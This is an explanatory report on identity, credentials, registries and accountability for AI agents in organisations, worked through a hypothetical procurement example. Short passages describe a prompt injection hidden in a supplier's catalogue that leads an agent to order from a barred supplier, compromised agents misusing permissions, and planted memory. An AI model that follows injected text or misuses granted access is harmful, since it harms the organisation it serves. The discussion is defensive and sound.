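# Interim identity practices for AI agents and their limits

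## What the interim practices are and why they were proposed

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. For example, it can look up the prices of office chairs, fill in the order form and send it, whereas a chatbot might just list the cheapest chairs. An organisation that deploys agents will eventually need to know which agent sent an order, who set it to work and who is responsible for the result. Most companies' login and permission systems date from a time when only human employees and fixed programs used them, so they fit agents poorly. Standards bodies and software firms are working on better systems. Meanwhile, governments and security agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identifier, tie it to a responsible person or department, and record every grant of authority.

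The clearest official version of this advice comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. IMDA offers the practices "in the interim", hence the name. It says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents commonly do some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. In its account, a language model does the reasoning, written instructions set the agent's role, memory carries information forward, and tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by changing a database or making a payment. IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent (its "action-space") from its freedom to choose its own steps (its "autonomy"). An agent that can make payments can do a lot of damage even if it follows a fixed procedure and so has little autonomy.

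### One purchase, three agents

In a hypothetical example, Maya is a procurement manager authorized to approve purchases of up to $5,000. She tells her purchasing agent to buy twenty office chairs. That agent starts a sub-agent whose only job is to compare prices. The sub-agent contacts several suppliers, and one replies through its own ordering agent, which is outside Maya's company and can quote prices and accept orders.

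Maya is the principal, the person on whose behalf the purchasing agent acts. Its supervisor, the person named as answerable for it, may be someone else, such as the head of procurement, who approved the agent's use but has never given it a task.

Each agent needs an identifier, a name or number that refers only to that agent within a given system. Anyone can type in an identifier, just as anyone can type in an employee's staff number. The agent therefore also needs a credential, such as a signed certificate or token, to prove that the identifier is its own.

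When the purchasing agent connects to the company's order system, the system runs two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A request can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the system may confirm that the request comes from Maya's purchasing agent but still refuse the order because the chairs cost $6,000.

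Maya can use the agent in two ways. Under delegation, she authorizes it to act for her while it keeps its own identity, so the order log records both its name and hers. Under impersonation, the agent uses her login, and the log records only her name. Impersonation in this sense need not involve fraud, since Maya may have shared her password willingly and the order may be exactly the one she wanted.

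Traceability means being able to establish afterwards which agent did what, for whom and under what authority. Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for the outcome and can be made to bear the consequences. A company could keep a perfect log of everything the price-comparison sub-agent did but have nobody responsible for answering for it, or it could accept the blame for every agent it runs without being able to work out what any of them did.

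### Why shared keys and borrowed logins leave no usable record

Suppose the chairs, which cost $4,900, arrive from a supplier Maya's company had barred, and an auditor wants to know how that happened. The credential the agent used almost entirely determines what the auditor can find out.

If the agent had Maya's login, the log shows that Maya's account placed the order at 14:02, but not whether Maya or the agent was using it. If she says she never saw the order, the auditor can't tell whether that is true. The missing property is what security engineers call non-repudiation, which requires a record good enough that a party cannot plausibly deny what it did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it. Fisher and Galluzzo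 report that people giving agents their personal and work credentials has "quickly become a common pattern". An agent can also act as the user without anyone sharing a password. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agents have all the permissions the developers have.

A shared API key has a different weakness. The key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to another program, and anyone who has it can make the request. If the procurement department has given three agents the same key, the auditor can tell only that the order came from one of them or from someone else who had seen the key. As NIST notes, keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a plain API key usually gives access to the whole service rather than just the part an agent needs. Sharing the key also makes a faulty agent hard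 to stop, because cancelling the key cuts off the other two.

One fix is to have the agent ask Maya before each step, so that her approval is recorded, but Fisher and Galluzzo doubt that this works when there are many requests. They compare it to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send a victim repeated confirmation prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. People who see too many requests from an agent learn to click "allow" by reflex, and the log fills with approvals that nobody thought about.

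Separate credentials are not enough on their own. Enterprise Security Tech, in its account of 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments or modify contracts while their actions look legitimate in the audit log. Every log entry can be accurate, since the agent had permission to take those actions. The interim practices therefore cover an agent's permissions as well as its identity.

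### What Singapore's framework asks for

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Compliance is voluntary. The identity advice is in the part of the framework on limiting risks before deployment. IMDA reasons that companies already rely on identity management to trace what employees do and hold them to account, so they should extend it to agents. It also warns of "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of agents that nobody manages centrally.

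The January version gave its advice under two headings. On identification, an agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or entity accountable for it, with a record of the capacity in which it acts. On authorisation, a person should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own, and the organisation should record the permissions granted.

Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, with a further update on 5 June. It kept both headings but made the advice under them much stricter. An agent's identity must now be cryptographically verifiable, so another party can check a mathematical proof instead of relying on the agent's claim. A central system should issue and track all agent identities, and authority should be narrow, short-lived and non-transferable. IMDA's list of changes in version 1.5 mentions none of these additions, so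 a company that read only the list would think the identity advice was unchanged.

| Practice | IMDA's advice in version 1.5 | Applied to Maya's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | The agent has its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically (verification new in 1.5) | It uses its own certificate, and neither Maya's login nor a departmental key |
| Answerable party | The identity leads to a supervising agent, a human user or a department | The procurement department answers for it |
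| Capacity | Records show whether the agent acts independently or for a specified user | The chair order carries Maya's name; a nightly stock check carries none |
| Central catalogue | One system issues and tracks all agent identities and their permissions (new in 1.5) | IT staff can find it on a list, notice odd behaviour and remove it when nobody needs it |
| Scoped authority | Authority is limited in scope and time, non-transferable and as small as the task allows, with a set route for requesting more (new in 1.5) | It may order furniture during this session and may not pass that permission on |
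| Human ceiling | The user cannot grant more than the user holds, and the organisation records the grant | Maya cannot give it a limit above $5,000 |

IMDA words much of this softly. Organisations "should consider" the practices, authority should "generally" be non-transferable, and the human ceiling is a "rule of thumb". Two of the entries also leave gaps for Maya's sub-agent. IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent, so the company could register the price-comparison sub-agent under the purchasing agent without naming a human beside it. The record would then include a human only if somebody had tied the purchasing agent to one. If the purchasing agent cannot transfer its authority, the sub-agent needs a new grant, but the identity advice does not specify who should make it.

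Other parts of the framework apply the same ideas. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant controlled through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack, recommends giving the agent dedicated identities and credentials and keeping logs that make every action attributable. For agents bought from a vendor, IMDA suggests that the company ask for identity tokens specific to each agent and logs of the tools each agent has used. If the vendor cannot supply them, the company should look for an alternative or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

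### The gaps IMDA concedes

IMDA calls the practices interim because it thinks present systems cannot handle agent identity robustly, and it gives three reasons.

Administrators usually set permissions in advance and leave them fixed, but an agent's needs change with the task and the risk. Maya's purchasing agent may need only catalogues in the morning and then, when a price looks odd, the supplier's contract. Granting access to everything the agent might ever need violates the principle of least privilege (no more access than the task requires), but if the administrator grants only the obvious permissions, the agent can't finish the job.

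Agents also serve several people at once, while login systems typically assume one person behind each account. Suppose the purchasing agent works for both Maya and her director, who can approve orders of up to $50,000. If the agent has one account with one limit, either Maya can spend ten times what she should or the director cannot use the agent for large orders. A record of whom the agent is acting for helps only if the order system can read it and apply that person's limit.

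Agents can also start other agents, which IMDA calls recursive delegation. An authentication system designed for a single, lasting individual does not easily accommodate a dozen price-comparison sub-agents that the purchasing agent creates for one task and then discards.

IMDA treats these as problems that engineers are already working on. It points to company identity systems that vendors have extended to agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID; the use of OAuth 2.1, an authorisation standard, in a common protocol for connecting agents to tools; and proposals for decentralised identity and dynamic access control. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) disagree in *AI Identity*, which reviews about 80 standards, regulations, papers and industry reports. They conclude that the remaining gaps, including accountability under recursive delegation, are structural and that "more engineering effort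 alone will not close them". If IMDA is right, an organisation that follows the practices now is preparing for standards that will solve these problems, but if the gaps are structural, it is unclear when the interim period will end.

### The American questions and the Singapore Consensus

The United States has so far produced mostly questions about agent identity. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST centre that builds worked examples of security standards. The paper covers much of the same ground as the framework from Singapore's IMDA, but it asks questions about practices that IMDA recommends. IMDA tells organisations to give each agent a unique identity, and Booth and colleagues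 ask what information that identity must contain and whether it should last or expire with the task. IMDA also recommends least privilege by default, and they ask how anyone can establish it for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". IMDA's framework does not fully answer that question.

The American project would also be narrower. It focuses on agents inside enterprises and leaves out, for now, external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover Maya's purchasing agent and its sub-agent, but probably not the supplier's ordering agent, unless the two companies already had an arrangement for trusting each other's software.

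Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. One respondent, the voice-security company Pindrop, argued that a system should verify which human authorised an action as well as which agent carried it out, and should check that a real person, not a synthetic imitation, was present. This goes further than IMDA's identity advice, which takes the authorising human as given. Fisher and Galluzzo also draw on the comments in their August post. They say, much as Singapore does, that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

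Practical guidance is still some way off. By mid-November 2026 the centre had released a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed a draft project description among the steps to come. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September executive order told US agencies to use it in place of "AI".)

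The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is "traceable identity", meaning unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. According to the report, these let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, help investigators attribute an action afterwards, and support intervention when an agent malfunctions or causes harm.

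The Consensus divides up the work further than IMDA's identity advice does. Deployers manage credentials over their lifetime. Cloud platforms tie a credential to the computing environment where the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. Model developers announce material changes to the underlying model, so that somebody checks the agent again. A catalogue entry can easily hide such a change. If a vendor replaced the model inside Maya's purchasing agent overnight, the agent would keep the same identifier and permissions but behave differently. Bengio and colleagues also ask organisations to decide in advance whether an agent's credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation if it is still running after the session in which a user authorised it.

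They are blunter than IMDA about sub-agents. They say systems now create, clone and destroy short-lived agents too quickly for lasting credentials to work, so each agent needs some temporary form of authentication.

Bengio and colleagues describe governance frameworks in several jurisdictions as converging on agent identity. They cite China's internet regulator, which has called for a central registration platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. IMDA's catalogue, by contrast, belongs to and serves a single organisation. The match between IMDA's framework and the Consensus does not independently confirm the convergence. IMDA had a seat on the Consensus's steering committee and supplied several of its writing coordinators and secretariat staff, and the Consensus cites IMDA's framework in support of the principle.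 NIST's agreement is stronger evidence, because Fisher and Galluzzo based it on comments on their own paper.

### How many organisations follow the practices

Few organisations treat AI agents as separate identities, though the exact share is hard to determine. Two widely repeated figures are that 21.9% do and that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues give both in one sentence, as if they were shares of the same total, with inherited human logins making up the rest.

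The numbers come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by the software company Gravitee. The survey behind it covered over 900 executives and technical practitioners, according to No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident*. Gravitee sells a platform for managing AI agents, and in its press release it describes the danger of ungoverned agents and then promotes that platform (Gravitee, 2026). The company therefore had a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, though this does not make them wrong.

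The 45.6% also seems to measure something narrower than Otsuka and colleagues imply. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, gives it as the share of technical teams that rely on shared keys for authentication between agents, and credits the figures to another vendor, AGAT Software. In Maya's company, that would cover the link between the purchasing agent and its sub-agent, but not how the purchasing agent logs in to the order system. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and subtracting them from 100 would not show how many organisations use human logins. The sub-agent problem is not hypothetical, since the same list puts the share of deployed agents that can create and instruct other agents at 25.5%.

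*69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (July 2026) reports that 32% of enterprises give each agent its own scoped identity, 69% report some sharing of credentials, and 54% report an agent security incident or near miss. The difference between the earlier 21.9% and this 32% may not reflect progress. No-Code IRL attributes the same 54% to Gravitee's report, so the figures may come from one survey that asked about identity in two ways.

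On the central catalogue, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the identity company Strata found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% have records that are not real-time, 32% plan to build a registry within a year, and 8% have none. In the same survey, 44% of respondents said they use or plan to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. NIST warns against these credentials. Okta, another identity vendor, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that a year earlier 91% of organisations were using agents but only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. Okta reports significant progress since then, but barely half now have a strategy for managing AI, which is a much less demanding standard than giving each agent a separate identity.

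Together, these surveys suggest that between a fifth and a third of organisations give their agents their own identities, and that about a fifth could produce an up-to-date list of their agents. Managers' confidence is a poor guide to how much control they have. In Gravitee's survey, as Otsuka and colleagues report it, organisations rated their confidence in their ability to govern agents at 82%, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked more narrowly whether current identity systems could manage agents effectively, only 18% of respondents were highly confident.

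## Giving each agent its own identifier

Before giving every agent an identifier, an organisation must decide what counts as one agent. Maya's purchasing agent consists of a vendor's language model, a set of instructions, some tools and a program that connects them. The company may run four copies of that program at once, and each copy may handle dozens of orders a day. An identifier could name any of these, and the choice determines how much an auditor can later learn about the order placed with the barred supplier.

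### What the identifier names

Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity. Model identity belongs to the trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it. Agent identity belongs to one deployment of a model with particular instructions and tools. Workload identity belongs to a single running program. Delegated identity is authority that a person or organisation has granted, often for one task. A model, agent or workload can carry it.

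Suppose that the company's HR assistant uses the same vendor's model as the purchasing agent.

| The identifier names | What the auditor can tell apart | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Agents built on different models | Whether the purchasing agent or the HR assistant placed the order |
| The configured agent | The purchasing agent and the HR assistant | Which of the four copies placed the order |
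| The running instance | The four copies | Which of that copy's jobs led to the order |
| The single task | Maya's chair order and every other job | Whether the same agent has made this mistake before, unless the record also names the agent |

The most workable choice is to give each configured agent an identifier and record the instance and task alongside it in the log. A model identifier is too coarse for an audit, and a task identifier is too short-lived to have permissions or a history.

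The main standards proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), also asks for a lasting identifier but attaches it to the running program. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays stable so that permissions and audit records can rely on it. It defines an agent as a program that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools, so the identifier does not cover the model itself. The six co-authors, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, wrote the proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026.

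A machine's address is a poor substitute for an agent identifier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Communication Networks* that an agent may run across several devices and move between them.

The company should also never reuse an identifier. If next year's purchasing agent had the same name as this year's, this year's orders would appear to be the new agent's work. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, specifies "non-reassignable" identifiers for platforms that host many agents per customer. Maya's company could call its agent `purchasing-17` and give the next one a new number.

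### Issuing the credential

The agent now needs a way to prove that it is `purchasing-17`. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with related IETF work, as the most mature option. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running programs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it predates AI agents. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new agent identity protocol, reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production.

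SPIRE is software that implements the standard, with a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIFFE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it isn't an AI agent.) Suppose Maya's company rents machines from Amazon and manages its programs with Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and copies programs across many machines. Kubernetes sorts programs into groups called namespaces and runs each program under a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person.

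An administrator first registers the agent with the server. Adapted from the examples in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the command might be:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://mayas-company/procurement-machines \
  -spiffeID spiffe://mayas-company/ns/procurement/sa/purchasing-17 \
  -selector k8s:ns:procurement \
  -selector k8s:sa:purchasing-17
```

The first option names the group of machines on which the agent may run, and the second gives the identifier that SPIRE will issue. The two "selectors" are conditions that a program must meet to receive it. Here the program must belong to the procurement namespace and run under the `purchasing-17` service account. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next, in these steps:

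1. The helper program starts on a machine, obtains an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the server as proof of which machine it is on.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon. It then gives the helper an identity of its own and a list of the programs that may run there.
3. The helper obtains certificates for those programs from the server and stores them.
4. The purchasing agent starts and requests its identity from the helper. It does not present a password.
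5. The helper gets the agent's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the agent's namespace and service account.
6. If every condition matches the registration, the helper gives the agent its certificate.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the helper normally replaces it halfway through its life, so the purchasing agent gets a new one about every 30 minutes. The short life limits the damage from theft, because a thief cannot use a stolen key after its certificate expires. Hourly replacement is practical only if it is automated, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*.

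An agent that uses SPIRE doesn't need a permanent secret, such as an API key, because it qualifies for its certificate by running in the right place under the right account. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity and forbid giving the language model access to any credential. The surrounding program holds the certificate and uses it when the model chooses an action, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing it.

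The certificate identifies the agent only to whatever is at the other end of the connection. Many companies route requests through a gateway, which ends one connection and opens another, so the order system might be able to identify only the gateway. One remedy is for the agent to sign each request with its private key, a method that Kasselman and colleagues include. The signature passes through the gateway to the order system intact.

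SPIRE also takes work to run because it requires dedicated servers and certificate authorities, as *AIP* points out. *AIP* proposes an alternative but acknowledges that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for fixed programs inside a company's own systems. SPIRE's checks also depend on knowing and controlling the machines that agents run on, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Maya's company can therefore check an agent that runs on its own rented servers, but not one that runs inside a vendor's service.

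### Filling in the registry

SPIRE's registration entry is enough to issue a certificate, but it would not tell an auditor much. It has no field for the agent's purpose, its model or the person who answers for it. The company therefore needs a fuller record under the same identifier. For Maya's agent it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `purchasing-17` |
| Purpose | Orders furniture and office supplies |
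| Answerable party | Procurement department |
| Acts for | A named user; for nobody in particular during the nightly stock check |
| Model | Vendor's name, model version and date of last change |
| Instructions | Version 14, approved 3 August 2026 |
| Tools | Supplier catalogues (read only); order system (read and write) |
| Spending limit | The user's own limit, which is $5,000 for Maya |
| Running copies | Up to four, on the procurement machines |
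| May start other agents | Yes, for price comparison only |
| Next review | 3 February 2027 |
| Status | Active |

IMDA's advice covers only some of these fields. The model and tool fields follow *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which recommends adding the model, its version and its capabilities so that other systems can assess the risk of a request. An order system could then reject large orders from an agent whose model had changed since its last review.

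On 2 June 2026, Singapore's government announced that it would keep a registry of this kind for the AI agents of its 150,000 public officers, according to *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* (Fon, 2026). Fon, an executive at the identity company Ping Identity, compares a registry to a human-resources system and wants it to cover both what agents have done and what they are allowed to do. For a busy agent, past actions belong in a log that uses the same identifier, because a registry entry with thousands of orders in it would be hard to read. Administrators should also check that the SPIRE server's audit log is on, because it is off by default.

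### Retiring the identity

When the company replaces the purchasing agent, an administrator should remove its permissions in the order system before deleting its SPIRE registration. Deletion stops new certificates but does not cancel the one the agent already has, which under the default settings has between 30 and 60 minutes left. In that time, an agent that still had its permissions and placed an order every minute could place up to 60 more. Kasselman and colleagues present short certificate lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. Waiting for a certificate to expire is reasonable for a routine retirement but too slow for an agent that is misusing money.

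Two details of SPIRE can unintentionally leave an identity active. Several registration entries can specify the same identifier, so the administrator must find and delete them all. An entry can also have an expiry date, but SPIFFE describes this as "a data management feature and not a security feature", so an administrator should not rely on it to shut an agent down. Agents may also have exchanged their certificates for tokens that work with older systems, which the administrator must cancel separately. The agent's registry entry should stay, marked as retired, so that an auditor who finds `purchasing-17` in an old log can look it up.

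The benefits are clearest for the three procurement agents that shared one API key. Once each has its own certificate, the company can let the purchasing agent place orders and restrict the others to reading catalogues. The log shows which agent ordered the chairs, and the company can shut that agent down while the other two keep working. These benefits depend on each certificate belonging to only one agent, which the usual setup does not ensure.

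### Copies and changed configurations

Kubernetes gives every copy of a program the same service account. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from a networking software vendor, illustrates the consequences with a company that runs four copies of a trading agent, all with the same SPIFFE identifier. One copy starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. because of patterns it learned from its own interactions, while the other three behave differently. The purchases are within the agent's permissions, and the company cannot tell from the log which copy made them.

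Several agents can also end up sharing one identifier. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and all the agents in one pod share its service account. If the company put the purchasing agent and an invoice agent in the same pod, both would receive the same identity. Diagrid's *Agent Identity & Security* says that this recreates the shared-key problem. Diagrid sells an alternative, but its description of pods matches the naming convention in Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026), which builds an agent's identifier from its namespace and service account.

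The vendor's article on the trading agents proposes adding an instance number to each identifier. SPIFFE allows this, but administrators then have to write permissions for copies that may not exist yet, unless they grant permissions to the part of the identifier that all copies share and log the full identifier. The number is most useful when each copy has its own memory, as the trading agents do. If copies start every task afresh, an auditor can learn almost as much from a record of the task.

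Attackers can also copy agents on purpose. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of copies presenting one credential to swing a vote or inflate a reputation score. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Copying agents takes only enough computing power, while a person would have to recruit accomplices. SPIRE makes this harder inside a company because a copy on an unapproved machine would fail its checks. It does not stop an administrator, or someone who has broken into an administrator's account, from starting more copies on approved machines.

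Changing an agent creates the opposite problem, since one identifier can refer to different things over time. The registration for `purchasing-17` is based on the namespace and account the program runs under. If someone deletes the instruction "never order from barred suppliers", or the vendor replaces the model, the namespace and account stay the same and the agent gets its next certificate as usual. An auditor who sees orders from `purchasing-17` in May and October cannot assume that the same instructions produced both, unless someone updated the registry after each change.

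### Crowded registries and missing agents

If the purchasing agent handles 20 tasks a day and starts a dozen price-comparison sub-agents for each, it will create 60,000 sub-agents in a year of 250 working days. At its default limit of 500 signings per second from one address, SPIRE could sign certificates for all of them in two minutes. But the staff who check the registry are unlikely to notice one suspicious entry among 60,000.

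Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities at companies, which found 144 for every human one. The total covers all kinds of software, so it does not show how many AI agents companies run, but it suggests that many registries will already be crowded when agents are added. A practical compromise would be to register the price-comparison agent once, as a type, and record each short-lived copy only in the log. Carleton's draft is partly similar, since the system that receives requests establishes trust once with the platform that hosts the agents. The compromise works only if all the copies have the same permissions, so a sub-agent with unusual permissions needs its own entry.

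Unregistered agents are harder to deal with. An employee can install an agent on a laptop and give it their own login without using SPIRE or the registry. The agent's requests then look like the employee's in the order system. A scan for unfamiliar software accounts would also miss the agent, because it has no account of its own.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict rules can make this worse. A company that blocks unregistered agents will also block some that employees use for legitimate work, and those employees may switch to tools that the company does not monitor. They call this a structural paradox, because looser rules would also reduce security. They do not measure how often employees do this, but it probably depends on how hard registration is. An employee who can register an agent in five minutes has little reason to hide it. Strict checks could then apply only to agents that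 spend money or handle sensitive data. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into tiers of this kind.

### The container and its contents

A registered agent with its own certificate can still act against its operator's wishes. Suppose a supplier's catalogue page contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to order from the barred company. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. The purchasing agent reads the page and places the order. Its certificate is valid, the helper program has checked it, and the log correctly names `purchasing-17`.

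Otsuka and colleagues see this as a flaw in every current way of authenticating agents. They argue that certificates and tokens authenticate the container but not its content, meaning the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next action. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that SPIFFE identifies which machine or program is running but not which model. They still consider SPIFFE compatible with their own proposal and would use it as one layer.

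The objection is correct, but it combines two problems, changes to an agent and the agent's intent. A company can, at least in principle, check whether an agent's model or instructions have changed, because both are data. No credential has ever established intent, even for people. Maya's staff card does not show whether she has taken a bribe. Her company manages that risk with spending limits and second signatures, and it can do the same for an agent.

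The comparison with Maya is limited because an auditor can question her about an order months later, whereas the agent may have no memory of it, and running the same model again may produce a different answer. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a valid credential is "necessary but not sufficient", which is a good reason to keep identifiers and combine them with other controls.

The standards drafts leave checks on an agent's software and configuration optional. Kasselman and colleagues allow a system to make these checks before issuing a credential, but do not require any particular one. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft even if one verifies an agent's instructions every hour and the other looks only at the agent's service account.

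### Binding the identifier to a hash

Several researchers propose to close part of this gap by linking the identifier to the model and configuration with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one comma in the purchasing agent's instructions would produce a different hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme that puts a hash of the model and its software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity.

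SPIRE can already do a limited version of this. Its documentation describes an optional check on the hash of a program's file. The check would detect a change to the program that runs the purchasing agent, but not to instructions it loads from a database or to a model running on the vendor's servers.

A hash is only as trustworthy as whoever calculates it, because a tampered agent that reports its own hash can report the old one. Ramil and colleagues make a similar criticism of the scheme that Otsuka's team describes. They call its model hash "inert metadata" because the system relies on an outside issuer to vouch for the hash. An attacker who took over the issuer could approve a different model, and nothing would check the model as it ran.

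One stronger method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that can prove to an outsider which code it is running. Another, described in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), treats the agent's program file as its identity and uses cryptographic proofs to show that this program, with this configuration, carried out the work. The paper includes a working prototype. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) goes further by deriving the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the agent's private key. A public blockchain checks at every step that the weights match the key and rejects a substitute.

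Maya's company would struggle to use any of these on its own. It rents its model, so it cannot inspect the weights or derive them from its own key. It could hash its instructions and tool settings, but it would need the vendor to prove which model had answered.

It would also have to decide what to include in the hash. Many agents have a memory that influences later decisions. If the hash covers the memory, it changes after almost every task. If it leaves the memory out, an attacker can alter the agent's behaviour by planting false information there, and the hash will still match.

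Ordinary updates also cause trouble if the hash is part of the identifier. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions creates a new agent, which needs new permissions and has no history. That conflicts with the requirement for a stable identifier. It would be better to keep `purchasing-17` as the identifier and put the hash in the certificate as an extra detail, which Kasselman and colleagues allow. The order system could then refuse an unapproved version, and the log would record which version placed each order.

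Four copies of the purchasing agent have the same hash, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Even a perfect hash would also prove little about behaviour, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. In the prompt injection example, nobody changed the model or the instructions, so the hash would match while the agent followed the attacker's text. A matching hash shows only that someone approved this version, not that the version was any good.

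Ramil and colleagues try to cover some of this with a "behavioural fingerprint", which compares an agent's performance over time with what its declared model should produce. They designed it to detect a swapped model even if the issuer has approved the swap. It is less likely to catch a single bad order, because buying $4,900 worth of chairs is normal for a purchasing agent and only the choice of supplier was wrong.

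The hash would still help the auditor. If it matches the approved version's hash, nobody had swapped the model or edited the instructions by the time the agent placed the order, so the auditor can turn to the web pages the agent read that afternoon.

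## Tying an agent to a responsible human

The auditor now knows that `purchasing-17` placed the order with the barred supplier and which version of its instructions it followed, but not which person has to explain the order. The registry entry lists the procurement department as the answerable party, but the department may have a dozen employees, most of whom have never used the agent.

### Four roles behind the owner field

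Putting one person's name in an "owner" field would be of limited help, because several people could each be considered the owner. A developer in the IT department built the agent on a vendor's model, an operations engineer keeps it running, Maya told it to buy the chairs, and the head of procurement can switch it off. If the field holds the developer's name, the auditor will end up asking the developer about a purchase that Maya requested.

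| Role | Who has it | What they can explain | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built the agent | The developer, plus a contact at the vendor | Why it has these instructions and tools | Registry, beside each version |
| Runs the agent | The operations engineer | Whether it was working normally that day | Registry, with start and end dates |
| Gave it the task | Maya | What she asked for | Log, beside each task |
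| Can stop the agent | The head of procurement and a deputy | Why it was still running | Registry, with the date of the last test of the off switch |

The log should name Maya as the task-giver because that role changes with every job. The nightly stock check runs on a schedule, so its log entry should name whoever set that schedule. The supervisor, who answers for the agent, should be one of the people who can stop it.

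Microsoft separates some of these roles in Entra Agent ID. An owner manages the agent's credentials and configuration. A sponsor is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A manager can request access for the agent but can't change or delete it. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, while owners and managers are optional. Requiring a sponsor is sensible, but the default can assign the wrong person. When a user creates an agent through an application without specifying a sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor, so a developer who left the field blank could become accountable for an agent that orders the company's furniture.

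IMDA gives an example from the accounting firm PwC, whose Singapore office uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a real business need and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI team builds the system and handles model changes, and the employees who request drafts must check them before relying on them. Listing these roles separately is clearer than having a single owner field, although the example leaves out who may switch the system off.

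### When the supervisor leaves

Suppose the head of procurement, who sponsors a purchasing agent and reports to the finance director, resigns. By default, Entra transfers sponsorship to the finance director, according to *Control 2.26*, a third-party guide to governing agents, so the sponsor field is never empty. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the transfer happens silently unless the company sets up notifications, so the finance director could become responsible for the agent without knowing it exists.

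When a sponsor leaves or changes jobs within the company, Microsoft's automated tasks can email their manager and any co-sponsors and then transfer the sponsorship. Internal moves are easier to miss because the sponsor's account still works. If a head of procurement moves to marketing, the registry entry still looks valid even though they no longer see any orders.

An email does not show that anyone has accepted the job. A safer handover would require the new supervisor to read the agent's entry, look at its recent orders and refusals, test the off switch and then sign. If nobody signs within two weeks, the company could suspend the agent's spending. *Control 2.26* similarly recommends that access expire unless a person renews it with a written business reason.

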